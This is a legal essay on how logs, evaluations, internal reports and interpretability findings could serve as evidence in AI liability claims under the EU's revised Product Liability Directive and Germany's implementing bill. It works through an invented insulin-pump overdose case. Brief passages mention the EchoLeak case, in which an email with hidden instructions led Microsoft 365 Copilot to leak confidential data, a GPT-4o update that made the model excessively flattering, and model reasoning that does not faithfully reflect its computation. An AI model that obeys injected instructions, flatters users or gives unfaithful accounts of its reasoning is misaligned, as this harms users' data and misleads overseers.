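# Interpretability evidence and the liability of AI developers in court

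## What has to be proved against an AI developer, and what evidence the developer holds

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which parts of a model's internal computation produce its outputs. If an AI system injures someone who then sues, findings from that research could serve as evidence, alongside more familiar material such as system logs, test results and company emails. The company that developed the model holds almost all of this material. It is part of the internal model evidence, which is everything a developer holds about how it built and tested its model and how the model behaved.

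Whether a court would need to see interpretability evidence depends on what the claimant (the person suing) has to prove. In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove fault, which is a failure to take the care the law requires. In a claim under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) ("the Directive"), the claimant must prove a defect, which means that the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, whatever care the manufacturer took. The same document can therefore be decisive in proving fault but nearly irrelevant to proving a defect, or the reverse.

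### Fault and defect

Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else's conduct has harmed them. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, and each state has its own version. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a product could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. The American case *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that restriction in the early twentieth century. Since then, according to Lawfare, an injured driver or even a pedestrian has been able to sue the car's manufacturer. A patient can likewise sue a model developer without having been its customer.

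The claimant in a negligence case must prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. To prove fault, the claimant must show what reasonable care required and that the defendant did less. Courts draw on earlier decisions and expert opinion, and they count it heavily against a company if it broke a safety statute or ignored precautions standard in its industry. These questions concern what the developer's staff knew, what they could have foreseen and what they did about it. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, so it was unclear what reasonable care would require of them.

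Manufacturers' negligence has always been hard for outsiders to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how tort law responded from the middle of the twentieth century with strict product liability, which reduces or removes the need to prove negligence when a defective product injures someone. The Directive follows that approach. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault, so a developer that took every sensible precaution can still lose. Courts judge defects objectively, by the safety that the public at large may expect given factors such as the product's foreseeable use, the safety rules that apply to it and the needs of its intended users. Expectations are particularly high for life-sustaining medical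 devices.

In practice, the two claims overlap more than this suggests. American product liability mixes strict rules with rules that resemble negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported that US courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product. In Europe, an injured person may be able to bring both claims, because the Directive leaves fault-based claims to national law.

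Negligence claims and claims under the Directive both require a causal link. In negligence, the link runs from something the developer did or failed to do, through the model's behaviour, to the injury. Under the Directive, it runs from the defect to the injury, so the claimant does not have to trace the defect back to conduct inside the company.

Scholars disagree about how much the opacity of AI models hinders liability claims. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue that courts can get around many "black-box" obstacles with ordinary standards such as reasonable conduct and defective design, because those standards depend on outcomes rather than on how the AI reached its decision (abstract reproduced on LexBlog). In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) are less optimistic, concluding that in either kind of claim an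 expert would need technical documentation and the system's logs from the minutes around the accident.

In one of their invented examples, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller in front of a similarly coloured banner. An expert with the logs might find that the stroller never appeared on the robot's list of detected objects. That would be decent initial evidence, but it would not rule out that the stroller's brake was off and it rolled into the robot. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Abraham and Sharkey's argument works best for fault and defect, while the stroller example is mostly about causation, where an outcome alone can fit several explanations.

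### Who has to convince the court, and how firmly

The party with the burden of proof must produce evidence for a fact and persuade the court of it. If nobody can establish whether a medical device or its user caused an overdose, a user who bears the burden loses.

The standard of proof is how convinced a court must be before it treats a fact as established. Evidence that makes it 70% likely that a model caused an overdose is enough for an American civil court but, according to orthodox doctrine, not for a German one. According to *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013), American and English courts ask whether a fact is more likely true than not, and the party with the burden of proof loses if the probabilities are exactly equal. German and Swiss courts instead require the judge's full conviction, which the German formula describes as a certainty that "silences doubt without completely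 excluding it". Scholars who quantify this threshold put it above 90%, with one figure as high as 99.8%.

Judges may demand less proof than the doctrine requires. Schweizer surveyed Swiss judges and judicial clerks, who named a high threshold when asked directly. But their answers about a civil claim implied a 50% chance of granting it when they were only 63% convinced of the claimant's facts. This is one survey in one country, but it suggests that the two traditions differ less in practice than in doctrine. German and Swiss law also relax the standard for facts that are notoriously hard to prove, such as causation in medical malpractice. The Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, so a claimant relying on the same logs could win in one member state and lose in another.

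Under a rebuttable presumption, a court treats one fact as proved once another is shown, unless the opponent disproves the presumed fact. The Directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The court presumes that the bottle was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. Presumptions can therefore change who needs internal model evidence. A claimant who benefits from one may not need the developer's files, and the developer may have to disclose them in its own defence.

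### Four kinds of internal model evidence

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over access to automated systems and identifies seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack: the model, its data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Several of these are used to produce evidence. A developer could give a court four kinds of records and findings on how its model behaved.

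A log is a record, written automatically as a system runs, of what the system received, produced and did, and when. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a bank account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that logs for agents include the user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the time of each step. When several companies' products work together, each company may hold only its own part of the record. Logs help mainly to show what caused the particular injury. Developers may keep them only briefly. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days.

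Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ezell and colleagues warn that this part of the log, though it reads like an explanation of what follows, is not always faithful, meaning that it does not always match what the model computed. It is therefore weaker evidence of why the model acted than of what it wrote. Even so, without it investigators can be unable to determine why a model acted. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or had identified them and complied anyway.

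An evaluation is a test of a model's behaviour under set conditions, with recorded results. The developer's staff or outsiders may run it, as when British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Evaluations are evidence of whether the product was unsafe and, if the results came in before the accident, of what the developer knew. They are much less informative about any single injury, and Cen and colleagues point out that a model's performance can change considerably when real conditions differ from the test.

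Internal reports and messages, such as design documents, incident reviews, records of changes to the model and emails, are the main evidence of what the developer knew and chose to do. In one version of the stroller accident, Fernández Llorca and colleagues suppose that an update had made the robot ignore more of its uncertain detections, because earlier versions kept mistaking harmless things for obstacles and left areas dirty. The log would show that the robot missed the stroller, while a change record might show that someone had made the robot less cautious to get cleaner streets.

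Such documents can still be wrong about causes. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone "may have played a part" when combined. A report like that proves what the company believed, but not what happened inside the model.

A mechanistic explanation identifies which internal parts of a model produced an output, and is tested by changing those parts. Making one takes specialists with access to the model's internals, so it will usually come from the developer's researchers or from outsiders whom the developer lets in. It is relevant to causation, and also to defect if it reveals a flaw that will keep producing the same error. Unlike a log, which is recorded as the system runs, a mechanistic explanation exists only if somebody has done the research. For a past accident, that research may involve replaying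 the recorded inputs on the same version of the model.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a situation in which other evidence may not be enough. A delivery drone injures a child, and a single opaque model turns the drone's sensor data into rotor commands without producing a readable list of detected objects in between. An expert could perhaps find correlations between possible causes and the crash, but might never establish which one caused it.

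A party can often do without access to a model's internals. Cen and colleagues argue that different forms of access can substitute for one another, so user logs, permission to query the model, and enough computing power to do so at scale might reveal as much. This seems right for defects, since anyone who can query a model enough times can measure how often it fails. It is much less convincing for fault, because querying a model can't reveal what an engineer wrote to a manager.

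### An invented case: the insulin pump

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent built on another company's general-purpose model gives dosing instructions to a home insulin pump. One night the pump delivers ten times the right dose, and the user is hospitalized. The model's developer holds that night's logs, an evaluation in which the model made 3 unit errors in 1,000 test dialogues, and an internal note that traces such errors to a feature (a pattern of activity inside the model) that confuses units.

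The damage is clear. The first evidence to check for the causal link is the logs, which may show that the tenfold dose came from the model, or that the model gave the right figure and the agent's other software or the pump garbled it afterwards. In the second situation, the patient probably has no case against the model's developer and must claim against whoever made the part that failed.

The evaluation is relevant to defect because even an error rate of 0.3% leads to repeated errors under daily use. If the agent consults the model four times a day, errors occur independently, and the rate in the home matches the rate in the test, a unit error occurs every 83 days on average. The chance of a full year without one is 0.997 to the power of 1,460, or about 1%. Because the estimate rests on only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. Even at 0.06%, each user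 would have roughly one unit error every 13 or 14 months, though not every unit error would lead to a tenfold overdose.

That looks hard to defend for a device that can kill its user. But the developer is in a better position than the pump maker. Under the Directive, a component's manufacturer is liable only if the component was itself defective and made the whole product defective. The developer can also argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be as safe as a medical device.

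The note matters most for fault. If someone wrote it before that night, the developer knew about the errors and thought it knew their source. Unless the developer then fixed the model or warned the pump's maker, the patient has a strong argument that it was careless, even if the note's explanation is mistaken. The note is weaker evidence of causation because it concerns unit errors in general. It could explain this overdose only if it were faithful and the feature played the same part that night, which researchers could test by replaying the logs on the same version of the model. The claim under the Directive may not need the explanation at all, because if the logs show that the model gave a dose ten times too high, the output was dangerous whichever feature produced it.

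## When a European court can order a developer to disclose internal evidence

Under Article 9 of the European Union's Directive, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. This strengthens claimants' rights in every member state. In Germany, for example, someone injured by a product has so far had weaker rights to the manufacturer's files than a company suing over a patent or a cartel. The patient in the insulin-pump case could use Article 9 to ask for that night's logs, the evaluation and the internal note about unit errors. But the article applies only to claims under the Directive, so a developer that wants to withhold evidence will probably start by arguing that the claim falls outside it.

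### Which claims fall under the Directive

The Directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or on the developer's servers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs) would probably be exempt if anyone may use, change and share the model. A company that builds the same model into a product it sells would not be exempt, and it is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product.

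When a defective model makes another company's product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, provided that the product's manufacturer built the model in or agreed to its connection. Making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. If the pump's maker sold the agent as part of the pump, the patient can sue the maker for a defect anywhere in the system. If the patient instead connected an agent that the maker never approved, the maker is liable only for defects in the pump itself.

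Under recital 13 of the new product liability directive, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of digital files, such as e-books, or the mere source code of software. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a directive's articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles.) The exclusion follows *Krone*, a judgment on the old directive, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong medical advice does not make a newspaper a defective product.

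Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, applies *Krone* to chatbots in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), his opinion on the German implementing bill for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee. He concludes that product liability law imposes no liability when a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice harms someone's health. He thinks this is the right result, because the concept of a defect leaves no room to weigh freedom of information against the protection of personality rights. That argument seems stronger for defamation, which the Directive doesn't cover, than for harmful medical advice.

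The Directive's text also gives good support to the opposite view, that the defective product is the program that produced the advice. Recital 13 lists AI systems as software and recognizes that software can cause damage through its execution. A chatbot computes each answer, unlike an e-book, whose content is fixed when it goes on sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Recital 17 treats the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component, although traffic data is information. Wagner concedes that one of the main arguments in *Krone*, the line between products and services, has become shaky now that the Directive covers some services. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a suitable case may take years to reach it.

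The exclusion probably makes no difference in the insulin pump case, because the agent sends its dose to a machine. Wagner understands excluded information as communicative content, and a command that makes a pump inject insulin is hard to describe that way. If a chatbot had told the patient the same wrong dose and the patient had typed it into the pump, the developer could rely on Wagner's view, and the court might never reach the question of disclosure.

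The harm must also be of a kind the Directive covers. The Directive compensates individuals for death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own. A job applicant whom a hiring model rejects because of her age therefore cannot use Article 9 to obtain evidence from the developer. After a crash caused by a defective product, the owner of a private car can claim under these rules but the owner of a van used only for business cannot, which Wagner calls absurd.

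### Older models and updates

Article 9 has no counterpart in the old directive, which continues to govern products that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the market "after" that date. Read literally, neither set of rules covers products that reach it on 9 December itself. Germany's implementing bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), closes this gap by applying the old law only through 8 December.

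Many models already on the market will stay in use for some time and be updated regularly. According to the bill's reasoning, an update brings older software under the new law only if it is a substantial modification, which makes the software a new product. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, the Directive requires the change to alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

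A patch that makes a 2025 model refuse more dangerous requests would not meet this test, so claims about that model would stay under the old law. If the developer retrained the same model in 2027 to calculate insulin doses, the purpose and the hazard would both be new, and the modified model would probably meet it. Cases in between are harder, such as when a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot but keeps the product's name. A newly trained model looks like a new product, but the developer may say it had planned the upgrade all along. Whether that is true depends on the initial risk assessment, which is an internal document, so a court may need internal evidence just to decide whether Article 9 applies.

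### From a plausible claim to an order

The claimant must already have sued, and must present facts and evidence that make the claim plausible. The Directive does not define "plausible". According to the German bill's reasoning, a claim will usually be plausible if the claimant's account, taken as true, would establish it and concrete indications give the account some probability. The German government took this standard from a 2023 decision of the Federal Court of Justice in a cartel case. It is far below the full conviction that German judges need for a final judgment. The insulin patient could probably meet it with hospital records, the pump's dose history and proof that the agent was setting the doses. The patient would not have to say what went wrong inside the model.

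The evidence must be relevant, and relevance depends on what the claimant has to prove. A claimant does not have to prove fault under the Directive, so a developer can object that a manager's emails about a rushed release are irrelevant. It would have more trouble withholding an engineer's message that the model confuses units, because the message bears on how safe the product was.

Courts must also prevent non-specific searches for irrelevant information, although the Directive lets national law determine how specific a request has to be. The required specificity could decide many AI cases, because an outsider can't name an evaluation that the developer has never mentioned in public. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, proposed that applicants describe the evidence as precisely as they reasonably can from facts accessible to them. That seems workable, since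 the patient could ask for all tests of unit errors in the model version that was running that night without knowing what the developer called them.

Under Article 9, a court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence at its disposal. This can defeat a claimant who sues the European importer or authorized representative of a developer based outside the EU. Both are liable alongside the developer, but they may have no access to its logs.

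Disclosure must also be necessary and proportionate. The court has to consider the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including people outside the lawsuit. A request for the patient's own logs from one night is modest. Logs from every user for whom the model confused units would be better evidence of how often it fails in real use, but they would contain strangers' medical conversations, which remain subject to EU data protection law. A court might instead order a count of the errors or an anonymized extract.

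### Trade secrets and readable evidence

Under Article 9, a court can order a developer to disclose trade secrets, but it can also take measures to protect them. It can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, or give the other side a redacted version, and it can keep such measures in force after the case ends. Under § 19 of the German bill, a court may classify information as confidential if it might be a trade secret, so the developer does not have to prove that it is one. People who receive the information must keep it confidential and may not use it outside the case, and the court can penalize them if they break these rules. At least one person from each party, together with that party's lawyers, must have access.

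Wagner calls for a different procedure, in which only the judges and neutral people such as court experts see the secret material, while the opposing party and possibly even its lawyers do not. Wagner accepts that such closed proceedings restrict the claimant's right to be heard, but argues that they also help the claimant enforce the claim and protect the defendant's legitimate interests. The EU's directive on trade secrets requires access for at least one person on each side. Wagner reads that rule as covering only lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, which would leave Germany free to introduce closed proceedings for product liability. The government's bill does not provide for them.

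The proposal would appeal to AI developers because leaked weights could give a competitor most of the product. Judges might therefore allow more access to a model if they could keep it away from the parties. But lawyers who can't see the evidence can't challenge an expert's interpretation of it, and when the evidence is a mechanistic explanation, the interpretation is likely to be what the parties dispute.

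A court can also require evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Recital 42 gives digital products as an example of where this may be useful. If a court did so, a developer could not satisfy the order by handing over a million lines of raw log. It might have to supply a timeline of what the agent received, which dose the model gave and what the pump did. The rule probably does not require a developer to explain what a model's weights do, although a claimant could argue that billions of numbers are understandable only with such an explanation. The rule governs how a party presents evidence, and an explanation of the model's computation would be a new finding.

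### Could a court order new interpretability research?

A court can fairly easily justify ordering a developer to disclose a log or report that already exists, but a mechanistic explanation often requires research that nobody has done. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". It is unclear whether that could include running new experiments on a model.

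The phrase comes from competition law. In a damages claim against the truck maker PACCAR over a cartel, a Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether defendants can be required to produce documents that do not exist yet. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-163/21* (2022), a party may have to create documents by compiling or classifying information, knowledge or data in its possession, but national courts must consider whether the workload and cost are appropriate.

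On a narrow reading, this allows a court to order a defendant only to rearrange existing material. Making a table of unit errors from old logs is compiling, and sorting the errors by type is classifying. Switching off part of a model to see whether its answer changes is neither, since it produces a fact that nobody had before. It is also hard to say that the result of an experiment is at the defendant's disposal before anyone has run it. According to Competition Policy International, the Court of Justice itself found that the wording of the competition rule tended to refer to evidence that already exists. The German government similarly told the Bundesrat that the disclosure rules concern only evidence that manufacturers already have and create no new duties to document anything.

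The first argument for a broad reading is the purpose of the rule. In *PACCAR* the judges went beyond what the wording most naturally suggested. Cartel Damage Claims (2022), a company that pursues cartel damages claims, reports that they emphasized the considerable asymmetry of information in cartel cases. Recital 42 gives the same reason for disclosure in product cases, and the asymmetry between a patient and a model developer is surely no smaller. The court's phrasing in *PACCAR* is also broader than that of recital 42 because it mentions knowledge and data, and the German bill's reasoning repeats the broader version.

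A saved model is data in the developer's possession. Running it on the inputs recorded on the night of the accident, and storing its internal activity, is arguably like querying a database, since both involve running a program on stored data to get an answer that nobody has written down. If so, no fixed rule bars a court from ordering this, but the order must be proportionate. Imgarten (2022), in *Disclosure of Evidence in Private Enforcement of Competition Law*, likewise sees *PACCAR* as calling for courts to balance the interests in each case.

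The narrow reading is more convincing for open-ended research, because people would not normally call months of experiments with an uncertain outcome "compiling" or "classifying". The rest of the Directive also supports this reading. Recital 48 reduces what claimants must prove when they would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. If the patient can win without that explanation, it is difficult to call an order to produce one necessary.

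It is harder to say whether a court can order a simple replay. If the developer still has the logs and the same version of the model, and its engineers replay inputs routinely, the work might take an afternoon. The output would show whether the model gives the tenfold dose again, which is useful evidence of causation even without examining the model's internals. A court that follows *PACCAR* closely could order a replay, but the developer could reasonably argue that the court lacks this power because a replay is still a test.

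A claimant who seeks access to the weights doesn't need the rule on new documents, because the weights already exist and the developer has them. An expert, not the defendant, would then do the experiments, much as an engineer takes apart a defective machine for the court. For such cases, § 144 of the German Code of Civil Procedure already lets a court order an inspection, appoint an expert and require a party to produce an object in its possession.

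Proportionality will often decide whether a court orders access to a model's weights. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an expert can do little with them without suitable computers and software. Article 9 covers evidence and does not mention computing time or help from the defendant's staff. A court could reduce the risk to secrecy by letting the expert work on the developer's own machines and take away only the results. It would still probably check first whether logs, evaluations and repeated queries to the model are enough. The case for access is strongest when they are not, as with the delivery drone whose single opaque model leaves no readable record of what it detected.

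### How Germany is implementing Article 9

A directive is addressed to member states, so the patient would sue under the national law that implements it. Each state has until 9 December 2026 to bring its law into force, and that law can be stricter or more lenient than the Directive only where the Directive permits it. Germany is replacing its Product Liability Act of 1989. The government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026, and the Bundestag's legal affairs committee held a public hearing on it in April. Section 19 of the government's bill follows Article 9 of the Directive almost paragraph by paragraph.

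The German government expected the new disclosure rules to cost very little. It assumed that someone would request disclosure in a tenth of the roughly 10,000 product liability cases a year. Each request would take a court 30 minutes, at €69.30 an hour, and a company 40 minutes, at €38.60 an hour. That comes to about €35,000 a year for all courts and €26,000 for all companies, or €26 for each company that receives an order.

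The Bundesrat found the government's figures for the courts implausible. It argued that more than a tenth of claimants will ask for disclosure, because they lose nothing by asking, and that the easier rules will also bring more lawsuits. It also thought that hearing the other side and handling the documents could use up the 30 minutes before the judge has decided anything. The government kept its estimate, citing the small number of product liability cases so far and the limits on disclosure.

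The Bundesrat's criticism seems right, at least for AI cases. An engineer could not find, check and redact the logs of a complex agent in 40 minutes. The total cost might still be modest. If claimants asked for disclosure in half of the 10,000 cases and each request took a judge ten hours, the courts' costs would be a hundred times the estimate, or about €3.5 million a year. The estimate is more interesting as a sign that the government had in mind companies retrieving documents from their files, not laboratories running experiments.

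Some German legal writers warned that § 19 would introduce American-style discovery and fishing expeditions. Wagner replies that these objections come too late, because the EU made the decision when it adopted the Directive and Germany has to implement it. He thinks the right to disclosure is too narrow, because it applies to harmonized product liability but apparently not to a negligence claim against the same manufacturer. He calls this distinction absurd when the claimant may have suffered the gravest injuries. A patient who relies only on fault would have to use the weaker general rules of German procedure.

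The bill also gives no right to evidence before a lawsuit begins, although the Directive would have allowed one. Wagner sees little practical need for it. A company that knows it will have to disclose its evidence in court has a reason to show it earlier if the evidence would persuade the injured person that a claim is hopeless. If the company refuses, the injured person can sue at once and obtain the evidence that way.

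Court-ordered disclosure works better when it is clear whom to sue. With an AI agent, the logs may be the only way to find out whether the model, the agent's other software or the device failed, but the injured person has to choose a defendant before seeing the logs. In Germany the losing party normally pays the winner's legal costs, which makes a wrong choice expensive.

### The insulin pump and a developer who is not sued

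The patient's safest course is to sue the pump's maker. Since the maker sold the agent as part of the pump, it is liable for defects in the whole system, so the patient doesn't have to know which part failed. The court could order the maker to disclose the pump's dose history, complaints from other users and its own tests of the agent. The patient may also have to hand over glucose readings or phone settings if the maker shows that it needs them for its defence.

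The model developer, which is not a defendant, holds the logs, the evaluation and the note. If the maker's contract entitles it to obtain the logs, the patient can argue that they are at the maker's disposal. The Directive doesn't define the term, but it seems to cover a document that a company can get by asking for it. Without such a contract, the maker has no means of obtaining the logs, so the court could hardly treat its failure to disclose them as a refusal. The penalty for refusing is a presumption that the product was defective. The patient probably couldn't get the developer's private note in either case.

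Article 9 gives the patient no right to evidence from third parties. Wagner regrets this, mainly because manufacturers must report safety problems to the product safety authorities, but doubts whether Germany could have added such a right, because the Directive harmonizes so much of the law. Recital 43 suggests that Germany could have, since it lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the Directive does not regulate. German courts already have a more limited power under § 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure to order a third party to produce documents that one of the parties has referred to, unless this would be unreasonable or the third party has a right to refuse testimony. The patient would have to know of the developer's note, or at least be able to describe it, and enforcing the order against a company outside the EU could be difficult.

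The alternative is to sue the developer as well. The patient then needs a plausible claim that the model was defective, and must make it without the logs. A tenfold overdose could come from a model that confused two units or a pump that misread a decimal point. A court should probably still accept the claim as plausible, since only the companies have the records that would show which happened. But if the logs show that the model gave the right dose, the claim against the developer fails, and the patient will normally owe the developer its legal costs.

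Once the developer is a defendant, the court can order it to disclose most of the internal evidence about the model. The logs from that night are clearly relevant and easy to produce. The evaluation bears on whether the model was defective, and the court could protect the test questions if the developer wants to reuse them. The note that traces unit errors to a feature already exists, so the patient can ask for it without relying on recital 42, even though a court probably couldn't order the developer to do the research needed to make such a finding.

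If the patient sues only the pump's maker and wins, the maker may want to recover the compensation it paid from the developer. It would then need the same logs to show that the model was at fault. Article 9 probably does not help it, because the right to disclosure belongs to people who claim compensation for damage from a defective product, while national law governs how companies recover from one another. A pump maker that wants to be sure of getting the logs should include a right to them in its contract with the developer.

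## Presumptions that replace proof of how the model failed

A patient who has obtained the developer's logs, evaluation and internal note may still be unable to prove that the model was defective or that the defect caused the overdose. Article 10 of the European Union's Directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lists five situations in which the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both. The developer can rebut each presumption, but the claimant can benefit from one without explaining how the model failed.

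| What the claimant must show | What the court presumes | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Damage and causal link |
| The product breaks a mandatory rule that protects against this kind of harm | Defect | Damage and causal link |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Nothing more about the cause, because it is part of the first step |
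| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of the two is hard to prove and likely | Damage and whatever the court does not presume |

The presumptions help only with proving that the defect caused the injury. According to the reasoning of the German federal government's bill, they do not help prove what financial consequences the injury had, because manufacturers have no special knowledge of those. The patient in the insulin-pump case would still have to show, under the ordinary rules, how much income they lost because of the hospital stay.

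### Withheld evidence

A developer that ignores a disclosure order faces a presumption that its product was defective. Recital 46 describes the presumption as an incentive to comply. Under § 20 of the German bill, the presumption depends on a court order, so turning down an informal request from the patient's lawyer doesn't trigger it.

This penalty is poorly suited to withheld logs because the presumption covers only the defect, and logs are mainly evidence of causation. If the logs show that the model gave the tenfold dose, the developer might prefer to withhold them, accept the presumption of a defect, and argue that nobody can tell whether the model or the pump caused the overdose.

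Refusing to disclose the evidence would probably be a bad risk for the developer. Once a product's defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. A presumed defect should count as established, since otherwise the developer would lose very little by refusing. The court would first have to decide which defect it is presuming, because no injury is typical of an unspecified defect. The sensible choice is the defect that the missing evidence would have confirmed or ruled out, in this case a tendency to give wrong doses. Member states can also add their own sanctions, because recital 43 leaves that to national law.

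### Broken safety rules

The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule in EU or national law. The rule must protect against the risk that led to the damage, so a breach of a rule on electric shocks would not help the insulin patient. Which duties under the EU's AI Act count as safety rules is a separate question.

Recital 46 extends this presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging information about their operation. A missing log function deprives the claimant of evidence, though it does not injure anyone by itself. Under the recital, a developer that must include logging cannot improve its position in court by leaving it out.

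Wagner sees a contradiction in how the Directive treats safety rules. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Under Article 10, if a product breaks a safety rule, the court merely presumes that it is defective. Wagner argues that a breach cannot both establish a defect and only create a presumption of one. A developer that broke a rule can try to rebut a presumption by arguing that its product was safe anyway, but it cannot do so if the breach is itself the defect. The German bill copies both provisions, which Wagner finds understandable because only the Court of Justice can resolve the contradiction.

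The logging example suggests one possible solution. Some rules determine how safe a product must be, such as a limit on how far a pump's dose may deviate from the setting. A pump that exceeds the limit lacks the required safety, so no presumption is needed. Other rules, such as a duty to build in logging, make accidents easier to investigate without setting a level of safety, and breaking one would create only a presumption. Under this reading, both articles would have an effect, but the text of Article 10 does not distinguish between the two kinds of rule.

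### Obvious malfunctions

The presumption for obvious malfunctions, which covers the exploding glass bottle, could be the easiest one for the patient to use against the pump's maker. The pump's dose history shows ten times the right dose, and the hospital records show the effect on the patient. Since the maker is liable for the whole system, this evidence may be all the patient needs. The maker could still dispute that the pump malfunctioned, for instance by showing that the patient entered the wrong settings.

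To hold the model's developer liable, the patient would first have to show that the model itself malfunctioned, which requires the logs. If the logs show that the model received correct readings and returned ten times the right dose, the malfunction is about as obvious as when a bottle explodes.

Many AI errors are less clear. For example, a model might recommend the standard dose of a drug to someone whose kidney disease would have led a good specialist to lower it. Experts might disagree about whether that is a malfunction, whereas recital 46 justifies the presumption with cases in which the defect is undisputed. A developer may also argue that an occasional wrong answer is normal for a language model. This argument is weak when the answer is a tenfold overdose, because a malfunction can be rare and still be obvious, as when a bottle explodes.

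### Damage typical of the defect

If the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. According to recital 47, courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. Few such cases will be public for a new AI product, so the claimant may need the developer's incident reports or evidence from other users' logs.

How precisely the claimant can describe the defect also matters. A tenfold overdose is typical of a model that confuses units, but no particular injury is typical of a model that "sometimes makes mistakes". The developer's evaluation is enough to describe the defect this precisely, and the patient does not need the internal note's explanation to show that unit errors lead to overdoses.

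The exact wording could decide some cases. Article 10 requires damage "of a kind typically consistent with the defect", while the German bill requires damage that is typically attributable to it. Suppose unit confusion nearly always leads to overdoses, but most overdoses come from patients' typing errors. An overdose is then consistent with the defect, but a German judge might hesitate to call it typically attributable to the defect. Recital 47 is closer to the German version, since it refers to damage typically "caused by" the defect.

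### Excessive difficulty

The fifth presumption matters most for AI because it applies when the evidence remains inconclusive. The court presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving it, even after disclosure, and shows that it is likely.

Recital 48 lists signs of technical or scientific complexity that courts should consider. They include an innovative medical device, the use of machine learning, complicated data that the claimant would have to analyse, and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". A claim over the insulin pump could involve all four. Even then, courts decide case by case, and the developer may argue that the claimant's difficulties are not excessive.

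The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. In AI cases, under recital 48, the claimant also does not have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. Without this rule, a patient might have needed an interpretability expert to prove that the model was too hard to interpret.

A claimant can therefore win under the Directive without any interpretability evidence. Under Recital 48, the need for a mechanistic explanation is a reason to lower the claimant's standard of proof. The claimant must still provide evidence that a defect or causal link is likely, and for a particular accident that evidence will usually have to come from logs.

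### How likely is "likely"?

Neither the Directive nor the German bill defines "likely", but the context narrows its meaning. It presumably requires more than plausibility, since a plausible claim is already enough to obtain disclosure. It must also require less than the usual standard of proof, often a "high degree of probability", because Recital 48 contrasts the two. A probability above 50% falls between these standards and matches the ordinary meaning of "likely".

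Claimants can argue for a lower threshold. Recital 48 requires only that the defect be "a likely cause" of the damage, and an accident can have several likely causes. If there is a 40% chance that the model caused an overdose, and a 30% chance each for the pump and the patient's settings, the model is the most likely cause even though the overdose was probably caused by something else. Claimants could also argue that a 50% threshold would not help claimants in Ireland, where civil courts already ask whether a fact is more likely than not.

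Neither argument seems strong enough. Article 10 itself requires that a causal link be likely, and a link with a probability of 40% is hard to call likely. Recital 48 describes the usual standard as "often" high, so the rule may change little in some countries.

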